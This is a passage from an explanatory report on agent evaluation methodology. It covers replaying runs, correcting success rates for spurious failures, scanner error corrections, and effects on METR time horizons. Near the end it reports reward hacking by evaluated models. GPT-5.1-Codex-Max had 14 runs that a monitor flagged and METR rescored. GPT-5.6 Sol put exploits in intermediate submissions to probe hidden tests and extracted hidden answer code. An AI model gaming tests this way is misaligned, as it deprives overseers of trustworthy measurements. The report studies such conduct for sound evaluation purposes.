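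To resume a run, evaluators must restore everything that affects what happens next, including the files, the agent's message history and running programs. Luan and colleagues' system feeds recorded model and tool results back to the agents until it reaches the chosen step, then makes the change and continues live. Small omissions can spoil the comparison between the original and resumed runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from tasks whose tools fail at random, restored them, and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. Nine of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 diverged when it was 20%. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Saving that position removed every divergence.

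Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator has to compare the copies with the original run. But the final grades were the same in all 24 cases, so the experiment doesn't show that such divergences would change a verdict about a real agent.

If the suspected cause is a random tool failure, such as a briefly overloaded service, it probably won't recur in the unchanged repeats either, so the evaluator has to reproduce it in one group. An evaluator can also add a fault to a successful run. *VERSE* (2026), a system for improving scaffolds, does this with coding runs, after replaying each run unchanged to confirm that it still solves the task. This kind of test shows that the fault can cause a failure, but not that it caused a particular one.

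An edit to the agent's messages can change more than evaluators intend. A hint makes the prompt longer, and it may carry extra weight because it appears to come from a user. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected the same wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from someone else than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning. A fairer control is a message with the same length and apparent source but no useful content.

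Correcting the messages may also leave the mistake's other effects in place. If an agent deleted a file at step 10, removing the mistake from its history at step 20 does not bring the file back. ChainSWE, a benchmark cited in the same paper, has agents fix a series of bugs in one code repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each came with a correct repository and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

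More than one fix may also be enough to prevent a failure. The agent in the invented run might have passed with the package installed, or with a message that one value was missing. Success after one fix shows that it was enough, but doesn't rule out that the other would have worked too. But a run with both a missing package and an over-strict grader may still fail if only one is fixed. Evaluators who suspect two faults need four groups of runs: one with neither fix, one with each fix alone, and one with both.

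### How many failures become successes

The only estimate for METR's own category of spurious failures is informal. In December 2024, a METR researcher replied online to the suggestion that if 70% of the failures of OpenAI's o1 were spurious, removing even some of them would greatly improve its performance. The researcher wrote that METR's criterion was rather broad, and that in experiments with earlier models, about half of the issues METR classed as spurious had been fixable with little effort. The comment includes no data or sample size.

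The estimate also describes how many issues someone could fix, not how many runs would then pass. If half of the issues are fixable with little effort and the agent passes 60% of the repaired runs, small fixes turn only 30% of spurious failures into passes. But the researcher reported substantial gains for o1-preview after a few days of work, so the estimate is no reason to dismiss easy fixes.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which a language model diagnoses a failed run and edits it. They used GPT-4o for both the agents and the diagnosis. The method splits a failed run into stretches that each follow one plan, guesses what went wrong in each stretch, and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. It then resumes the run from a checkpoint three times. The tasks came from AssistantBench, GAIA (questions for general-purpose assistants) and GSMPlus (mathematics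 problems).

| Tasks | Passed before any edit | Success after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 7% | 17.6% |
| GAIA, all levels | 10% | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 42% | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 91% | 49.0% |

The first column follows from the number of failed tasks in each set, and the second covers only runs that had failed. Edits worked best on the task sets that agents already passed most often. Easier tasks may be easier to repair, but reruns that passed by chance would produce the same pattern, and the main results include no replays without edits to distinguish between these explanations. The 49% for GSMPlus is therefore especially hard to interpret.

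Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three edited runs succeed. An agent with a 30% chance of success on every repeat would meet this standard 22% of the time without any useful edit. On the three AssistantBench and GAIA sets, they tested 234 diagnoses:

- 49 (21%) were validated.
- 16 (7%) were partly validated, because the agent followed the edit and got further without finishing.
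- 46 (20%) were refuted, because the agent followed the edit and made little or no progress.
- 123 (53%) were inconclusive, often because the agent did not carry out the edit.

According to one refuted diagnosis, a browsing agent failed because it didn't find a data file, but it had already opened that file. In the edited runs, the agent was told to open the file, did so, and still failed the task. Rerunning the task was clearly more useful here than only reading the transcript, since the wrong explanation might have sounded plausible in a written report. But many other cases were inconclusive because the proposed fix was never tried.

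*ReplayRCA* includes a placebo, which makes its results easier to interpret. Among 13 diagnosing models, the average effect of the replacement action ranged from 32.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair. These results apply to small agents in one simulated business, and the researchers excluded runs that ended in infrastructure errors or used up their steps. The figures therefore don't measure how often a failed run succeeds after someone repairs a broken service or raises a limit.

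Of the 33 failed runs on tasks with images, the agent never opened an image in 17. Replacement actions improved success by an average of 50.2 points in those runs, compared with 27.6 points in the other 16, where the agent had looked at the images. This difference is consistent with METR's idea that an overlooked step is easier to fix than a weakness in understanding, although the two groups contained different tasks.

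Replay has so far done less to locate the decisive step. Chen and colleagues let a diagnosing agent rerun a failed system from a suspected step to see what would have changed. The agent's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers in 220 runs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the replay altered the input at one step and followed only three further steps, so it usually couldn't show whether the change would have led to a pass.

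### Gains from adding missing tools

A missing tool is easier to test than a bad plan, because evaluators can add it without telling the agent how to solve the task. In Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, installing missing Python packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate on the InterCode benchmark from 68.6% to 78%. Failures fell from 31.4% of tasks to 22%, a net reduction of 30%. If missing packages had affected only half of the original failures, the fix would have turned about 60% of those into successes. The published summary doesn't give the share of failures affected, so the actual rate is unknown.

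Kirgis and colleagues claim that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by over 10%, citing this result and Epoch AI. Transluce's gain is 9.4 percentage points, or about 14% in relative terms. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Tools are only one part of a scaffold, so these figures don't measure the effect of tools alone.

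Changing several things at once can produce a large gain while revealing little about any one cause. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier work, by using better prompting, tools and multiple attempts. This was good evidence that the earlier tests had understated what the models available at the time could do. But extra attempts raise a score on their own, since an agent that passes 30% of the time will pass at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

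### What happens after the first fix

Fixing one fault may let the agent continue only until it meets another obstacle it can't overcome. In one GAIA task tested by Ma and colleagues, the agents never got beyond planning before the researchers' edit. The edit told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a web page to find a link to a paper, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, their method solved this task and two others. They don't report runs with the new tools but without the edits, so the tools alone might have been enough.

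The conversion rate should fall as more of the task remains. Suppose a task has ten equally difficult stages and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one once the original fault is fixed. It will finish the task 80% of the time if one stage remains, 33% if five remain, and 11% if all ten remain. A conversion rate measured on short tasks would therefore overstate the effect of the same fix on long ones.

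The evidence from *ReplayRCA* fits this only in part. When diagnosing models chose to replace the final action of a run, 90% of the continuations succeeded. Most of these runs had failed because a single action was missing at the end, so the high rate is unsurprising. Replacements in the middle of a run succeeded least often, and earlier ones succeeded somewhat more often, even though more work remained. One possible reason is that an early correction comes before the agent issues wrong refunds that it can't reverse.

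Where the rerun starts matters for the same reason. If the fault in the ten-stage example occurs at the start of the ninth stage, resuming there gives the agent a 64% chance of finishing, while restarting the task gives it 11%. The 64% estimates the chance that the failed run would have passed without the fault, while the 11% is the agent's expected success rate in a new evaluation with the fault removed.

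### Fixes that reveal part of the solution

A fix can also raise the score unfairly by doing some of the agent's work. In one *ReplayRCA* task, the agent had to work out a customer's compensation for late deliveries, pay it and send an email. In the original run, the email was missing or lacked required content. The table shows four of the proposed corrections.

| Diagnosing model | Replacement action | Passed with the fix | Passed without it |
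|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Send a new email with a total in the subject line | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Change the amount of one refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The new email produced the best result, but Grok had written the missing part, leaving the agent little to do except close the task. Those successes are good evidence that the email caused the failure, but weak evidence that the agent could have written the missing part itself. Looking up an order worked less often, but the agent still had to interpret what it found, so those successes are better evidence of its own ability. Even this fix gave the agent some help by telling it which order to examine.

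Canale and Soulis limit how much the diagnosing model can help the agent by allowing only one replacement action, deleting free-text fields such as the reason for a refund, and shortening other text. This stops the model from passing a plan to the agent, but the replacement action can still contain part of the answer.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing the fix before they look at the solution and applying it to every task. In the invented run, a general reminder to check that every required value is present would reveal less of the solution than the name of the right `numpy` function. Installing a standard set of packages for every task also reveals less than installing the one package a particular task needs. If the fix also raises success on tasks that never had the fault, it is probably helping the agent in some other way.

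*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose its action again at the suspected step, without outside hints, and measures how the outcomes change. Any improvement then comes from an action the agent could already produce. The method has been validated only on synthetic examples. It can't test whether a missing package caused the failure, because the package would still be missing for every new choice. It also can't distinguish an agent that lacks an ability from one that has a strong habit of not using it, since both may keep choosing the same wrong action.

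## Adjusting a success rate for spurious failures

To correct a success rate, evaluators need the number of spurious failures and their conversion rate, which is the share that would otherwise have succeeded. The arithmetic is simple, but it always requires an assumption about runs that never took place.

### Four ways to treat a spurious run

METR's guidelines allow three ways of dealing with a spurious failure in the final test:

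1. Fix the fault and run the task again.
2. Patch over the fault and let the agent continue from that point.
3. Count the run as a success.

A fourth way is to exclude the run from the count. Kirgis and colleagues excluded whole tasks when they dropped half of τ-bench Airline.

Fixing the fault and starting again gives the score closest to what the agent would get in a sound evaluation, but it requires a full new run. Patching requires less rerunning because the agent keeps its progress, but the result depends on where the agent resumes and how much the patch reveals, as the previous section explained. Counting the run as a success requires no rerun and is accurate if the agent did the work and a faulty grader rejected it, but it is generous if the run crashed at the third step.

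Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can either treat tradeoff failures as spurious, or try to fix the most important ones on the development tasks and count any that remain in the final test as real. They should choose before the final test, because the choice changes the number of failures they correct.

### The general estimate

Suppose an agent makes N runs, of which S succeed and K are spurious failures. If a share c of the spurious failures would become successes without the fault, the adjusted success rate is

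(S + cK) / N.

Take an invented evaluation with 100 runs, 30 successes and 28 spurious failures. The other 42 failures are real.

| Treatment of the 28 spurious failures | Implied c | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 0 | 30% |
| Exclude them | 0.417 | 30/72 = 41.7% |
| Assume that half would succeed | 0.5 | 44% |
| Count them all as successes | 1 | 58% |

Excluding spurious runs implicitly assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. Setting S / (N − K) equal to the general estimate and solving for c gives c = S / (N − K), which is the success rate of the remaining runs. This assumption is reasonable for a server crash that is equally likely to affect any task, but doubtful for a missing statistics package, which affects only statistical tasks, because the agent may be weaker at those than at the others.

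Exclusion can also leave very few runs. If an agent passes 5 of 100 runs and reviewers class 90 failures as spurious, exclusion gives a success rate of 50%, based on ten runs. If the agent passes none, exclusion gives 0% however many failures were spurious. With 90 spurious failures and no passes, the general estimate gives a range from 0% to 90%, which shows that the evaluation measured almost nothing.

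Different faults can have different conversion rates. Suppose the 28 spurious failures consist of 6 correct answers that the grader rejected, 10 runs with a missing package and 12 refusals. With conversion rates of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, they add 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 successes, and the adjusted rate is again 44%. If evaluators list the causes separately, a reader who doubts one rate can change it without redoing the rest.

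If the published score is an average over tasks, evaluators should make the correction within each task first. For example, an agent might pass nine of ten runs on one task and one of ten on another, where eight of the nine failures are spurious. Excluding the spurious failures after pooling all the runs gives 10/12, or 83%, because this removes most of the second task's runs. Excluding them within each task gives 90% and 50%, which average to 70%.

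The published evidence on c is thin, so evaluators should measure it on their own failures where they can. If repeats with the fault fixed succeed at a rate f, and unchanged repeats of the same runs succeed at a rate u, then

c = (f − u) / (1 − u).

With f at 65% and u at 30%, c is 0.5, not 0.65.

### The bias from reviewing only failures

Reviewers usually look for spurious causes only in failed runs, so excluding the runs they label spurious can raise the success rate even when the labels are wrong. Suppose the 100 runs contained no faults, and a careless reviewer labelled 28 of the 70 failures as spurious at random. Excluding those 28 would again give 30/72, or 41.7%, so the rise from 30% is not evidence that the labels are correct.

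Rerunning the 28 failures instead would also raise the score. If the agent has a 30% chance of success on every run, about 8.4 of the reruns will pass, raising the expected score to about 38%. Chance alone would add at most this much on average. The gain is smaller when tasks differ in difficulty, because the failures are then concentrated on the harder ones. An agent that always passes 30 tasks and always fails the other 70 would gain nothing from reruns.

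METR ran into this problem in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its reviewers read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model, identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated the result without them. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. METR does check successful runs for cheating and rescores unambiguous cases as failures. But neither check is likely to catch a wrong answer that the agent reached without cheating and the grader accepted.

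The remedy is to label and treat successful runs the same way as failed ones. In the invented evaluation, reviewers would search the 30 successes for the faults they found in the 28 failures, then exclude every run that had one. The adjusted success rate would depend on how many of the successes had such a fault.

| Successes with the fault | Success rate with the fault | Success rate without it |
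|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0 of 28 (0%) | 30 of 72 (41.7%) |
| 4 of 30 | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 26 of 68 (38.2%) |
| 12 of 30 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

In the last row, the fault made no visible difference, and excluding all 40 affected runs leaves the score unchanged. Labels assigned at random to all 100 runs would be expected to give the same result. Rerunning all 40 affected runs should also leave the score about the same, because some of the 12 successes will turn into failures and offset the failures that pass by luck.

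Kirgis and colleagues recommend measuring the difference with a risk ratio, the success rate with the label divided by the success rate without it. The ratio is 0.33 in the second row and 1 in the third. When there is enough data, they suggest using a statistical model that also accounts for differences between tasks and agents. In their audit, the two models that judged τ-bench runs did not see the grade.

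Treating successful and failed runs equally requires labels that can apply to both. "Stopped before finishing the task" can hardly apply to a success, so a better label is "submitted with more than half the budget left and without running a check". If many successful runs also fit that description, stopping early probably did less harm than it appears from the failures alone.

Reviewing successes can also lower a score, for example when the affected runs happened to succeed more often than the others. METR's guidelines treat a significant fall after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. Evaluators can limit that risk by defining each fault and deciding how to treat it before they see the grades. If the score still falls, they can publish both scores and the list of affected runs.

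### Correcting for a scanner's errors

If a scanner assigns the labels, its count includes false flags and misses real cases. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

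The correction starts from the two sources of flags. If a share π of the failures really has the fault, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a scanner flags tool failures in 14 of the 70 failed runs, or 20%. Mohl and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity for this fault at 0.74 and its specificity at 0.89. With those values, the true rate is 0.09 / 0.63, or 14%, which is 10 runs instead of 14. At the ends of the 95% interval for sensitivity, 0.42 and 1.00, the true rate is 29% and 10%. If half of these runs would have succeeded without the tool failure, the adjusted success rate is 35%, with a range from 34% to 40%.

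At these error rates, if fewer than about 30% of runs have the fault, a scanner flags more runs than have it, because false flags outnumber missed cases. Above that rate, it flags too few.

These error rates may not hold for failed runs, since Mohl and colleagues did not report them separately for passes and failures. Failed runs may contain more error messages unrelated to the outcome, which a scanner could mistake for tool failures. If specificity among failures were 0.85, the estimate would drop from 14% to 8%, and at 0.80 it would be zero. At 0.74, the specificity measured on the development transcripts, the estimate would be negative, which is impossible for a proportion.

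The label is also broader than the correction requires, because it includes runs in which the agent worked around the broken tool. Evaluators who use the corrected rate for K should measure the conversion rate c on a sample of all failed runs with a broken tool. Measuring it only on runs in which the tool clearly caused the failure would make c too high.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags true cases and non-cases equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. For tool failures, J is 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 4.6 flagged 20% of the failures, the formula would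 give a true rate of 133%, and each additional percentage point of flags would raise that estimate by 11 points.

Comparing two agents is riskier still, because a scanner may read one agent's transcripts more accurately than the other's. Fiedler tested the equivalent problem with models that judged answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the judgements with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not fit both. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

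An evaluator who claims that one agent's failures are more often spurious than another's should therefore measure the scanner's error rates on both agents' transcripts. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each agent, the difference between the two values, and that difference's confidence interval. Even a small difference in J doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. In a test on mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J was similar for both, but applying the same correction to both still produced a confident difference between them.

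The margin of error should cover both the scanned runs and the labelled runs used to measure the scanner. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + π² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the flagged rate among n scanned runs, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ runs without the fault, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ runs with it. With 70 scanned failures and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 14% in the example has a 95% margin of about ±17 points. With 7,000 scanned failures the margin is still about ±9 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about specificity, since most of the runs have no fault. For a fault this uncommon, the formula favours labelling about four runs without the fault for each run with it.

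This formula assumes that runs are independent, but ten attempts at the same task are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in a study of peer review. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers of the same paper were similar, and the study corrected the resulting rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula. To calculate the margin of error, it drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, applied the formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. Evaluators of agents can do the same by drawing tasks instead of papers. The study assumes that GPT-5.4's error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

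### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Evaluators can avoid borrowing error rates by having people label a random sample of the failures they want to correct. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine such a sample with a model's labels for the rest, without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that amounts to

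estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the other runs − flagged rate in the sample).

Suppose reviewers read 100 of 1,000 failures and find a tool failure in 15. The scanner flags 22 of the same 100 runs and 20% of the other 900. If the scanner's weight, λ, is 0.45, the estimate is 15% + 0.45 × (20% − 22%), or about 14%. The estimate moves down because the scanner flagged a higher share of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more tool failures. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the scanner is biased.

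The next table compares three ways of using the 100 human labels, assuming a true rate of 14% and GPT-5.4's error rates.

| Use of the 100 human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Count the faults in the sample and ignore the scanner | ±7 points |
| Measure the scanner's error rates and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula | ±11 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6 points |

A scanner of this quality adds little to what the reviewers find themselves, and using it with the Rogan–Gladen formula makes the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None of the seven judges they tested gave a corrected estimate with lower variance than human labels alone, although a stronger judge or an easier task can reverse this.

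Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to be representative of the scanned ones. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the fault is more or less common in the labelled runs, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the scanner's error rates are the same in both sets. A random sample from the same set of failures is representative by design, but a published set of labelled transcripts from other benchmarks probably isn't. An evaluator with only published error rates has to use the Rogan–Gladen formula and should treat its result as rough.

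Neither method can remove a bias that reviewers share, such as a habit of blaming the environment for every failed installation.

### The risk at each step of a long run

Even a rare fault has many chances to occur in a long run. Suppose each step has the same risk h of a spurious fault that ends the run, such as a lost connection the agent can't recover from, and that this risk doesn't depend on earlier steps. The chance of completing n steps without such a fault is then (1 − h)ⁿ. The table uses h = 0.5% and an agent that would pass 80% of tasks of any length if there were no such faults.

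| Steps in the run | Runs that escape a fault | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 200 | 37% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A reader of the last column would conclude that the agent can't handle long tasks, but in this invented example its ability doesn't depend on task length. Dividing each measured rate by the share of runs that weren't interrupted gives the original 80%. This is equivalent to excluding the interrupted runs, and it assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others.

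To estimate h, evaluators can divide the number of fatal faults by the total number of steps in all runs, including successful ones. For example, 28 fatal faults in 14,000 steps give a risk of 0.2% a step. A rate per run would be harder to apply to other tasks, since a run that ends early has had fewer chances to hit a fault. Only faults that end the run should count, because agents recover from many tool errors. If they recovered from four in five of the faults above, the risk of a fatal one would fall to 0.1% a step and 82% of the 200-step runs would avoid one.

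The first of the calculation's two independence assumptions is that a fault at one step doesn't make a fault at the next more likely. Outages often violate this assumption because they last for a while. If 0.5% of steps are faulty but the faults come in bursts of ten, a burst starts at only about one step in 2,000, and about 90% of 200-step runs have no faults.

The other is that faults must be unrelated to whether the agent would have succeeded. This may fail on hard tasks, which tend to need more steps, less common software and more outside services. An agent that is stuck also makes more tool calls, so it is more likely to hit a fault in a run it was going to fail anyway. Suppose half of 100 runs are on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

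| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without faults | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Runs stopped by a fault | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 35 of 100 |
| Successes observed | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Success rate after exclusion | 36/45 = 80% | 2/20 = 10% | 38/65 = 58% |

Excluding the 35 interrupted runs gives a success rate of 58%, well above the true 45%, because most of those runs were on tasks the agent usually fails. Only 20% of them would have succeeded without the interruption. Correcting the easy and hard tasks separately and then averaging gives the right answer. Evaluators don't know in advance which tasks are hard for an agent, but they can group tasks by how long they take people, or correct each task separately if it has enough runs.

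If evaluators can't remove a random fault, a 200-step rerun has the same 37% chance of avoiding it, so they will need an average of 2.7 attempts to get one clean run. They should stop at the first clean run and accept its result, whether the agent passes or fails. Rerunning the task until the agent passes would give it extra attempts at the task itself.

### What to report

An adjusted rate is hard to interpret without the numbers used to calculate it. Evaluators should publish at least the following, shown here for the invented evaluation.

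| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 30 of 100 runs, or 30% |
| Bounds, with all spurious failures counted as failures and then as successes | 30% to 58% |
| Assumed conversion rate, its source and the adjusted rate | c = 0.5, from reruns with and without the fix; 44% |
| Labelling error | Two reviewers agreed on 22 spurious failures and disagreed on 12; at c = 0.5, this gives 41% to 47% |

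The bounds matter most when nobody has measured c. They can be far apart, as with METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported by eWeek, although that dispute was over cheating rather than spurious failures. The bounds also depend on the labels. If all 12 disputed failures were spurious, the upper bound would rise from 58% to 64%. If reviewers found that three of the successes came from a leaked answer, the lower bound would fall to 27%.

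The ranges in the table exclude ordinary sampling error. With 100 independent runs, a raw rate of 30% has a 95% margin of about ±9 points, and the margin is usually wider when some runs repeat the same task. Even if evaluators repeated each of the 28 failures five times with the fix and five times without it, the margin on the conversion rate c would still be at least ±0.12, which moves the adjusted rate by about 3.5 points in either direction.

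If a scanner supplied the labels, the report should also give the flagged rate, the scanner's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and the kind of runs used to measure them. It should state whether reviewers or scanners also examined successful runs. Fiedler adds that when J is low, evaluators should weaken their claim rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable number. With a scanner like Sonnet 4.6 for tool failures, that means publishing the raw rate and correcting it only after people have read a sample of the failures.

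## How corrections change time horizons and safety conclusions

Relabelling one failure changes a success rate by a predictable amount, but its effect on a time horizon is harder to predict because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of many lengths. Relabelling a few failures on long tasks can change the horizon substantially if the suite has few long tasks or the agent's horizon is close to the length of the longest one. In METR's published evaluations, different treatments of broken tasks and cheating have changed a horizon by amounts ranging from 28% to more than 20-fold.

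### How a few long tasks move the curve

An example protocol that METR (2024) published has a simple scoring rule that makes the effect easy to calculate. It sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, from 1–4 minutes up to 64–256 hours. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is then

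H = 4^L / 60.

An agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero above, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Suppose the fifth level (4–16 hours) contains five tasks, and the agent always completes one of them, but a broken grader rejects every run. Correcting the grader adds 0.2 to L, which multiplies the horizon by 4^0.2, or 1.32. If the level had 20 tasks, the same correction would lengthen the horizon by only 7%.

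METR now fits a logistic curve, as the first section described, and there the position of the faulty tasks matters too. Take an invented suite of 105 tasks, 15 at each of seven lengths that double from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Two agents have success rates exactly on curves with b = 1 and horizons of 2 and 8 hours. Both always fail the same three 16-hour tasks, which turn out to be broken. Refitting the curve gives these horizons:

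| Treatment of the three broken tasks | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 2 h | 8 h |
| Exclude them | 2 h 2 min | 9 h 8 min |
| Count them as passes | 2 h 25 min | 12 h |

The three tasks make up less than 3% of the suite, but counting them as passes adds about 20% to the shorter horizon and 50% to the longer one. The first agent's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, where results on both shorter and longer tasks limit how far the curve can shift. The only tasks longer than 8 hours are 16 hours long, so results on them have a large effect on where the second agent's curve crosses 50%. Counting even one broken task as a pass would raise that agent's horizon from 8 to 9 hours.

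Corrections on long tasks also flatten the curve. When the three tasks count as passes, the first agent's 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to 25, even though its results on short tasks haven't changed. METR explains in a note on the limits of its method that a curve with two parameters cannot fit high and low success rates separately. The measured horizon therefore depends partly on the choice of curve, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with other models for this reason.

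Horizons at very high reliability are even more sensitive to flawed tasks. If 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, no agent can score above 98%, and according to METR's note, every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero.

### Seven tasks and 14 runs

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how large such corrections can be. On 170 tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To check whether real limitations explained this figure, METR recalculated it without seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed access or tools the agent didn't have. Its reviewers had found these tasks in failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Excluding them raised the final model's horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

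The seven tasks were 4% of the suite. A 28% increase equals about 6 to 11 weeks of progress at the doubling times of four and seven months that METR used for comparison. It is also similar in size to the effect of changing how the human testers' times are averaged. METR's note on its method estimates that using an arithmetic instead of a geometric mean would make the average times about 25% longer.

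Removing the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes, so Codex-Max was about 18% ahead both before and after the correction. The tasks were chosen from failures by an early version of Codex-Max, which could have favoured that model, but the equal gains are fairly good evidence that the faults had not distorted the comparison. However, a safety threshold applies to the absolute horizon, which is still biased because only failed runs were reviewed.

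METR made a correction in the other direction for reward hacks, runs in which an agent passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. A monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27. Reviewers confirmed 14 of these, and METR rescored them as failures. This lowered the estimated time horizon by more than an hour and the upper end of its interval from 10 hours to 6. The monitor had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models, but it might miss a new kind of hack, which would leave the estimate too high.

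| Treatment of reward hacks | All tasks | Without the seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Count as successes | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 15 min |

The highest estimate is nearly twice the lowest, although the two differ only in the treatment of seven tasks and 14 runs. All four estimates are inside the original 95% interval, but that interval does not account for the choice between them. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, which treats every label as correct.

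METR also looked for signs of under-elicitation. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so the token limit probably caused few failures. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did much worse than METR's, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour. A simple scaffold with "autocompaction", which shortens the agent's history when it gets too long, also appeared to do worse. METR couldn't run these scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator who had used only Codex might have reported less than half of METR's estimate, a larger error than the one from the seven tasks. But on CORE-Bench, Anthropic's own scaffold greatly improved Claude Opus 4.5's score, so evaluators can't assume that a developer's scaffold is better or worse than their own.

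METR also checked whether broken tasks had limited the horizon any agent could reach. It built a composite agent that, on each task, matched the best agent it had tested. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks, so the suite could measure horizons well above Codex-Max's. METR warns that the composite is biased upward, because it picks the luckiest agent on each task and may include reward hacks. Removing the seven tasks raised its horizon by 56%, twice the increase for Codex-Max. This fits the invented example, where faulty tasks had more effect on the agent with the longer horizon.

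METR scored two long tasks by hand, which provides some evidence that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Each task would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The final model and the earlier version together made five attempts at each task and failed every time, as GPT-5 had. One attempt got noticeably further than GPT-5's.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

By June 2026, how METR treated disputed runs mattered more than anything else it could measure about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

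| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

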